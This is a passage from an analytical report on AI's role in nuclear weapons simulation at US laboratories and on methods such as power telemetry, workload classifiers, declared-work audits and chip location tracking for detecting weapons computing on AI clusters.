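AI might also reduce the amount of simulation a programme needs. A surrogate model is a neural network trained on simulation results to predict them quickly. Suppose an airflow simulation takes ten hours, and engineers run it for 1,000 different shapes, using 10,000 hours of computing. They then train a network on the results to predict the drag of a shape in a hundredth of a second. The network can assess another 100,000 shapes in about 17 minutes, while the original code would need a million hours. But training it requires the first 10,000 hours of simulation, so if the engineers only wanted to compare a few hundred shapes, simulating them directly would take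 less computing.

A surrogate also copies the mistakes of the simulation it was trained on, and it is unreliable outside the range of its training data. For example, an aircraft's drag rises smoothly with speed well below the speed of sound, then climbs sharply near it. A network trained only on slower flights will probably predict that the smooth rise continues.

Weather forecasting is a good public example of both the speed and the weakness of surrogates. GraphCast, a neural network that Google DeepMind published in 2023, produces a ten-day global forecast in under a minute on one AI chip. It was more accurate than the leading conventional forecast, which takes a supercomputer far longer, on about 90 per cent of the measures its developers tested. GraphCast replaces the same kind of calculation as a surrogate does, though it is not strictly one because it learned from records that combine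 simulations with decades of real measurements.

In 2025 Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested how well a similar model, FourCastNet, could forecast storms of a kind missing from its training data. They trained one version on all the records and another without any tropical cyclones of category 3 or above. The two were about equally accurate for ordinary global weather, but the second could not accurately forecast storms of category 5, the strongest. When the researchers removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model did have some skill at forecasting them there. The network could therefore apply what it had learned about strong storms in one basin to another, but could not predict how strong storms behave from weak ones alone.

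The equal scores on ordinary weather are worrying for weapons designers because they gave no warning of the failure. A nuclear designer working without tests might never notice a similar failure. The safest use of a surrogate in a weapons laboratory is therefore to explore small changes to designs the laboratory has already tested, and to check the most interesting results with the full code. This again favours established nuclear states. Developers of conventional weapons can also benefit, because they can use a wind tunnel to test the best designs found with a surrogate. A newcomer without a trustworthy simulation has no reliable data to train a surrogate on.

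Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) describes a project on its Venado supercomputer that used an AI model with billions of parameters to predict how materials fail.

Some very large speed-ups do not involve neural networks. Before El Capitan moved to classified work, it ran a tsunami-warning program that Livermore calls 10 billion times faster than existing methods. The program does most of its physics calculations in advance, leaving only a small one to run when an earthquake strikes. As with a surrogate, the quoted speed-up excludes the work done in advance.

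### Language models in the laboratories

Los Alamos announced a partnership with OpenAI in January 2025, and by August OpenAI's o3 model was running on Venado. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) says the machine had moved to a classified network and that researchers from all the NNSA laboratories share it. In October a nominee for a senior NNSA post told the Senate that the agency was using AI in its programme to modernise warheads, according to The Washington Times (2025). These statements are good evidence that the laboratories use language models, but they don't measure how much the models help.

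Adapting old codes to new chips is one of the more promising uses of language models. A model can suggest a new version of a routine, and programmers can run both versions on the same inputs and compare the answers, which would catch many of the model's mistakes without a nuclear test. If this works well, AI could shorten the years of programming a laboratory now needs to adapt its codes to a new type of computer. In January 2026, Los Alamos still described this as something to explore. Its director of weapons codes told Gibson that the current rewriting would make it possible to investigate AI for the codes and for developing them.

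Language models may also help younger staff find what earlier designers wrote. Los Alamos has a tool that uses AI to make classified documents searchable. This could recover some lost expertise, but only in a laboratory that has the documents. A newcomer might save time by using a language model to learn general physics or write ordinary software. The model cannot supply measurements it has not been given, or establish whether an untested weapon will work.

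### The Genesis Mission

The largest American programme for using AI in science is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched on 24 November 2025. The Energy Department leads it and wants to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and equip them with AI. Much of the work is civilian. Horwath (2026), in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*, puts the programme at $5 billion and reports that Los Alamos and Sandia will lead 13 projects, including work on fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals. By October 2026 the first year's total had reached 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). This total shows how much research the department is funding but doesn't measure the results.

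NNSA is also planning two new computers for Los Alamos, Mission and Vision, which will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips (NNSA 2026). NNSA's head, Brandon Williams, said in June that the government could "no longer set the pace" in AI and that a procurement cycle of five to seven years was too slow, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*. Faster purchases would put more pressure on the programmers, who needed about five to seven years to prepare for Sierra.

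The most concrete result so far is Aires Tide, an experimental flight test vehicle that NNSA (2026) calls the first tangible demonstration of Genesis. The three weapons laboratories and NNSA's Kansas City plant used AI, simulations on Venado and El Capitan, and 3D printing to develop it. In May 2026 they dropped it twice from 32,000 feet over a test range in Utah, and NNSA describes both flights as successful.

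NNSA says the vehicle was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster to develop than with traditional manufacturing. It gives no costs or dates for a comparable vehicle, so outsiders cannot check either figure. Even if both are right, they do not show how much AI contributed, because 3D printing alone can save a lot of time and money on a small number of parts. To separate the two effects, NNSA would have to compare the vehicle with a similar printed one that the same teams designed without AI. The project also had two supercomputers, a factory, a test range and the staff of three weapons laboratories, which few other programmes could match.

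## How could weapons work on an AI cluster be detected?

A company that rents out an AI cluster can measure much of what its chips do, and it usually knows who is paying. A government that runs its own cluster in secret won't share that information, so outsiders have to look for external signs such as purchases and buildings. Published research deals far more with clusters whose operators cooperate, and most of that work is about detecting AI training rather than weapons codes.

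### What an operator can measure

Workload classification uses measurements such as power draw, network traffic or processor counters to infer what kind of job a computer is running. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines which of these measurements cloud companies could use to help enforce AI rules.

The simplest record is the bill, which shows how many chips a customer rented and for how long. Customers can't easily falsify it, and it puts an upper limit on how much computing they did. That limit helps show whether a customer could have trained one of the largest AI models, which can't be done on a few dozen chips. It is much less useful for detecting weapons simulation, because a few dozen chips may be enough.

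A chip draws more current when more of its circuits are busy, so its power draw changes with what the program is doing. In each cycle of AI training, the chip runs a batch of data through the network, works backwards to find how each of the model's numbers should change, and then changes them. That final update moves a lot of data but needs little arithmetic, so the power dips briefly. A simulation also repeats a cycle, once for each time step, but its dips are likely to differ in rhythm and depth.

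Network traffic shows which computers exchange data and how much. In a grid simulation, each computer mostly exchanges data with the few that hold neighbouring cells. In AI training, whole groups of chips regularly combine their results, so the traffic spreads across the group.

Processor counters record events inside a chip, such as the instructions it has completed or the data it has read from memory. AI training uses hardly any double-precision operations, so even the small share that Los Alamos measured in its fluid codes would stand out. Finding none would be weaker evidence that a cluster was not doing weapons work, because a program can emulate double precision with lower-precision operations.

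Reading very detailed counters can slow a program badly. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) cites a method that used 24 counters to distinguish types of AI inference (the use of a trained model) with 87 to 93 per cent accuracy, but made the program take 13 to 54 times as long.

Six cloud companies told Heim and colleagues that providers often already collect power and network data to keep their machines running well. Providers normally cannot look at a customer's code or data.

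### Simulation or AI training?

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models, in training and inference, and of 25 non-AI workloads. They trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to sort the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work. It was right 97 per cent of the time, even for AI models it had not seen before. Always guessing "training" would have been right 55 per cent of the time. With 1/256 as many measurements per second, the classifier was still about 95 per cent accurate, so a simpler sensor might be enough.

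The non-AI workloads were an idle chip and small test programs that sorted numbers, copied memory or multiplied matrices. None was a full simulation code, which alternates between many such operations and may often wait for data, so the 97 per cent figure may not apply to such codes.

The researchers also disguised training as inference in four ways, and tested whether a classifier trained on any three of the disguises could detect the fourth. It detected at least 99 per cent of the hidden training for three of the disguises, and 48 to 88 per cent for the other. Adding a rule aimed at that disguise raised the figure to at least 98 per cent. The disguises reduced training speed by 28 to 69 per cent. A weapons laboratory on a rented cluster would have more reason to disguise a simulation as AI work, but nobody tried this.

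Rahman and Tajdari built a classifier that uses readings Nvidia chips already report, such as power and temperature. Their data covered 93 AI training workloads, 59 of them disguised, and 40 inference workloads, but only 19 workloads that were not machine learning. According to Gargiulo and Kulp, accuracy averaged 98.2 per cent across twenty types of disguise that were absent from the classifier's training data, but was only 42.6 per cent for the hardest. The readings pass through software that the operator controls, so the operator could falsify them. This hardly matters to a cloud company checking its own customers, but an inspector who distrusts the company needs a separate sensor, access to the chips and probably a permanent presence on the site.

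Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, tried to identify types of neural network from jobs run on a university cluster. They had 3,430 jobs of 26 types, and gave their classifiers one minute of data on seven measurements from each graphics chip. The best classifier was right 93 per cent of the time when the minute came from the middle of a job. The best result for the start of a job was 83 per cent, possibly because loading data produces similar readings for every network. The readings clearly contain a lot of detail, but every job was a neural network, so the experiment did not test whether the readings can distinguish AI from simulation.

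Heim and colleagues think that operators can "likely" tell scientific computing from AI. The experiments make that plausible for customers who are not hiding anything. Even a perfect classifier would miss some weapons work, because a laboratory that trains a surrogate model on its simulation results is doing AI training.

### Military or civilian simulation?

An operator that knows a customer is running a simulation still has to find out what the customer is simulating. Most of the relevant experiments come from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a civilian laboratory in California, whose researchers wanted to know whether people were misusing its supercomputers. In 2014, researchers were caught misusing a National Science Foundation computer to mine cryptocurrency.

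Copos and Peisert (2020), in *Catch Me If You Can*, put one power sensor on a rack of 36 computers and ran twelve benchmark programs, which imitate common scientific calculations, fifty times each. A classifier then tried to identify each program from its power use. Two programs finished too quickly to classify. Of the other ten, the classifier identified three perfectly, but it recognised only 3 per cent of the samples from a fourth. It recognised every sample from a fifth, but it also mistook most of the other programs for that one, so 83 per cent of those identifications were wrong. Copos and Peisert gave each program the same input every time, so they did not test whether the classifier could distinguish a program working on a lorry from the same program working on a missile, which is the distinction that matters most here.

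Messages between processors contain more information. Whalen, Peisert and Bishop (2012), in *Multiclass Classification of Distributed Memory Parallel Computations*, collected 1,681 logs from 29 scientific programs in fields such as astrophysics, weather, fusion and nuclear physics. Each log entry gave a message's type, size, source and destination, and how often it was repeated. The best classifier, which tried to identify the program from a single entry, scored 88 per cent on a measure that combines the share of a program's entries it found with the share of its identifications that were right. That score may be too high, because entries from the same run could apparently appear in both the training and the test data.

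The classifier mostly confused programs that used the same kind of mathematics or the same library of mathematical routines. This is a serious problem for detecting weapons work, because military and civilian simulations often share both. The classifier did fairly well on three programs for fluid motion, with scores between 76 and 96 per cent, but it had been trained on examples of all three. To find a weapons code this way, an inspector would need examples of it, which no weapons laboratory would willingly supply. A laboratory that used ordinary airflow software would have no distinctive code to find.

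The input does leave some trace. Whalen and colleagues show that the messages sent by one molecular simulation program changed with the arrangement of the molecules. The researchers in these experiments did not try to infer the simulated object from such a trace.

An easier approach is to compare a job with what the user said it would be. *Fingerprinting Communication and Computation on HPC Machines*, an earlier Berkeley paper, proposed checking whether a running program resembled what the user normally ran or had requested time for. In a workshop presentation, Peisert (2016) also asked whether users might be running something illegal, such as classified work. This comparison could expose someone who books time for weather forecasting and runs something else, but it would not expose an engineer who declares an airflow simulation and then simulates airflow around a missile.

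The approach is most practical where users run few different programs. Copos and Peisert say 10 to 50 applications often make up 60 to 80 per cent of the work at a supercomputing centre, so an unfamiliar one may be noticeable. A commercial cloud probably has more varied customers. Recording messages also uses computing power. Berkeley Lab says the early methods used so much that nobody adopted them, and the lab now offers power measurement instead.

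### False alarms and customer checks

Suppose that a cloud company runs a million jobs a year, and ten of them are illicit weapons work. Its test flags 99 per cent of illicit jobs and clears 99 per cent of legitimate ones. The test will probably flag all ten illicit jobs, but it will also flag 1 per cent of the legitimate ones, or about 10,000, so only about one alarm in a thousand is real. If an analyst needs a day to investigate each alarm, the company needs about 45 analysts.

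Nobody has demonstrated a test for weapons simulations that is nearly this accurate. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high for classifying AI work, because of what could happen to a customer the company wrongly reports to a regulator.

Checking who the customers are helps much more than running the same test again, which would leave most of the false alarms in place because a civilian code that resembles a weapons code will resemble it every time. Suppose the company finds that 1,000 of the million jobs came from customers with ties to weapons programmes, or with owners it cannot identify, and tests only those. The table shows how the results differ depending on whether the illicit jobs are among them.

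| Jobs tested | Illicit jobs among them | Accuracy both ways | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000,000 | 10 | 95% | 9.5 | 50,000 | 0.02% |
| All 1,000,000 | 10 | 99% | 9.9 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 from suspicious customers | 9 | 99% | 8.9 | 9.9 | 47% |
| 1,000 from suspicious customers | 2 | 99% | 2 | 10 | 17% |

In the third row, nearly half of the alarms are real, although the test is no better than before. In the last row, most of the illicit customers use respectable names, so the company never tests eight of the ten illicit jobs. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that customers can falsify much of what they report. They suggest adopting the methods of banks, which investigate the ultimate owners of high-risk customers and sometimes commission intelligence reports on them. Under the American rule of November 2026, chip suppliers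 already have to find out how data centres check their customers.

Cloud companies can thoroughly check the customers who train the largest AI models because only a few customers rent tens of thousands of chips. The scheme that Heim and colleagues propose depends on this small number, which lets a cloud company ignore nearly all its other customers. Weapons simulations have no comparable minimum size. Northwestern Polytechnical University ordered time on only 24 A100s, and to catch similar orders, a cloud company would have to investigate a great many universities and engineering firms.

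That order also shows how much a customer's name can reveal, because the reason for suspicion was the university's identity. Measurements would at best have shown the operator that the university was running structural and airflow calculations, which it had openly asked to do.

### Checking declared work

Inspectors could also ask an operator to declare what every chip had done, and then check the declarations. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how this might work if governments had agreed not to train AI models above a certain size. Each data centre would keep a register of its chips' work, and inspectors would verify parts of it. If the unverified chip-hours were too few for a forbidden training run, inspectors could be satisfied that none had taken place.

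This argument is much weaker for weapons simulation. An operator that accounts for 99 per cent of the time on its 10,000 chips still leaves the equivalent of 100 chips unexplained. That is far too few to train one of the largest AI models, but four times as many as Northwestern Polytechnical ordered.

Inspectors could check a declaration by rerunning part of the job on computers that both sides trust and comparing the results. A match proves that the declared program and data produce the declared output. For a simulation, the inspectors could also examine the input to see whether it described a lorry or a missile. No other method here distinguishes civilian from military work so directly. But car and aircraft makers would be reluctant to hand over their designs, and the inspectors would need enough expertise to recognise a suspicious one. The results might also differ slightly even if the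 declaration was true, because parallel computers can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. Scher and Thiergart describe computers that both governments trust as "a tall order".

Inspectors would not have to re-run everything. If a fraction p of the records is false, the chance that k random checks find at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that if 0.1 per cent of records were false, 3,200 checks would have a 96 per cent chance of detecting at least one. If ten jobs in a million (0.001 per cent) were illicit, the same formula implies that inspectors would need almost 300,000 checks to be 95 per cent sure of finding one. Sampling moments of chip time instead of jobs would work better, because a large simulation may occupy many chips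 for weeks. If illicit work takes up 1 per cent of chip time, about 300 checks give the same confidence.

Cankaya and colleagues also propose recording all the traffic that enters or leaves a cluster. A device on the cables to the outside world would compute a hash of the data, which is a short number, and send only the hashes to the inspectors, so they would learn no secrets. Later the inspectors could demand the original data behind any hash, and the operator would have to send it to a secure facility for checking. The operator could not substitute other data, because nobody can practically find different data with the same hash. The device would also remove hidden messages from the timing and addressing of the traffic. An optical splitter would let the operator see everything sent to the inspectors, so neither side would have to trust a processor that the other had built.

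The recording would prove that the operator had not later changed its account of what went in and out. It would make it hard to get the results of secret work out of the cluster unnoticed, though it would not directly prevent the work itself. The researchers assume that most of the traffic is to and from customers of a language model, and that somebody else will solve the problem of repeating those calculations exactly. A cluster for scientific computing would have less uniform traffic. The answer to a weapons design question may also be tiny compared with an AI model, so a limit on leaks that is strict enough to stop someone smuggling out a model may not stop them smuggling out the answer. The device is still a design, and its inventors expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers.

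A third proposal is to build the reporting into the chips. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest that AI chips could issue signed certificates stating how large a job was or how many hours the chip had been active. If nobody had tampered with the chip, a certificate would prove the amount of computing but not its purpose. They treat distinguishing AI from non-AI work as a further goal. Scher and Thiergart describe a related device, a tamper-resistant processor that could be attached to an existing chip and compare the chip's memory with the declared job. They thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years.

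Inspectors could also limit the traffic between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between them. A company could then run a language model but would find it hard to train a very large one. The limit would do little to stop weapons simulations, because a single group of 128 H100s has a double-precision peak of about 4.4 petaflop/s, which is enough for a great deal of useful work.

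Physical inspections could start at once wherever a government allowed them, but Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that most of the other methods needed years of development. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists both classifying and verifying computing work as unsolved problems. Researchers have since begun to test parts of the approach. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the electrical current supplied to an H200 to check declared AI work, which is a narrower task than identifying an unknown program.

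### A cluster run in secret

A government that hides a weapons cluster will not admit inspectors or share its logs. But its weapons laboratories may be well known, so outsiders often have somewhere to start looking.

Procurement records have been the most productive public source on China because they list the buyers and the chips. But a government can easily stop publishing them, and Chinese military buyers have already used shell companies.

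Research papers can show which chips a laboratory used and for what calculation, as those from China's nuclear weapons laboratory did. But they appear long after the work, and a laboratory will not publish its most sensitive results. Sometimes the absence of papers is also evidence. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and concluded that they were working on a bomb.

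Satellite images can show a new hall, cooling equipment or a larger electrical substation. They work best for very large AI sites, which can use hundreds of megawatts, but a weapons cluster could be far smaller. The 758 H100s that reach the American limit of 12 million TPP fit into about 95 servers. Each server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so together they need roughly one megawatt, not counting cooling, which is as much as a large office building can use. Twenty-four A100s need only about 20 kilowatts and would fit in one room.

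Electricity use has the same weakness, and outsiders seldom have access to meter readings. A research centre with wind tunnels or powerful lasers already uses a lot of electricity at irregular times, and that use could easily hide a megawatt of computing. Images and power data are therefore more useful for finding a machine the size of El Capitan, which draws about 30 megawatts, than a modest cluster at a known laboratory.

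People may be a better source of evidence than satellites. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective for many kinds of claims, and both have many precedents. The US government learned of the American computers in Russian weapons laboratories largely because a minister boasted about them. Intelligence agencies presumably have other sources, but the public can rarely judge how good those sources are.

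### Tracking the chips

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking AI chips instead of searching for secret data centres. Only a few companies make the chips, hidden buildings may be hard to find, and better methods may soon let several smaller sites train one AI model together. The last reason matters less for weapons simulation, which would slow down if spread across distant cities, though a weapons laboratory may need only one site.

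Servers in known places could check roughly where a chip is by sending it coded messages and timing its replies. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres a millisecond. If a reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Delays can make a chip seem further away but never closer. This method may be enough to confirm that a chip is still in Western Europe, for instance, but it cannot identify the building.

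The method depends on a secret key inside the chip. Anyone who extracted the key could answer for the chip from somewhere else, and Scher and Thiergart think chips probably need better protection against this. If a chip stops answering, it is also hard to tell whether its owner has moved it, unplugged it or thrown it away.

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a matching bill in the House the same month. As introduced, Cotton's bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require that controlled AI chips have a way to verify their location. Exporters would have to report chips that turned up in the wrong place or had been tampered with. The idea resembles RAND's 1996 proposal for electronic tags, but a device built into the chip would be harder to remove.

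Location checks would be most useful against smuggling, since they would reveal if a chip sold to a company in Malaysia was moved to China. They would not reveal whether a Chinese institute was renting the same chip over the internet, or what it was computing. They also would not cover Chinese-made processors, such as those in LineShine.
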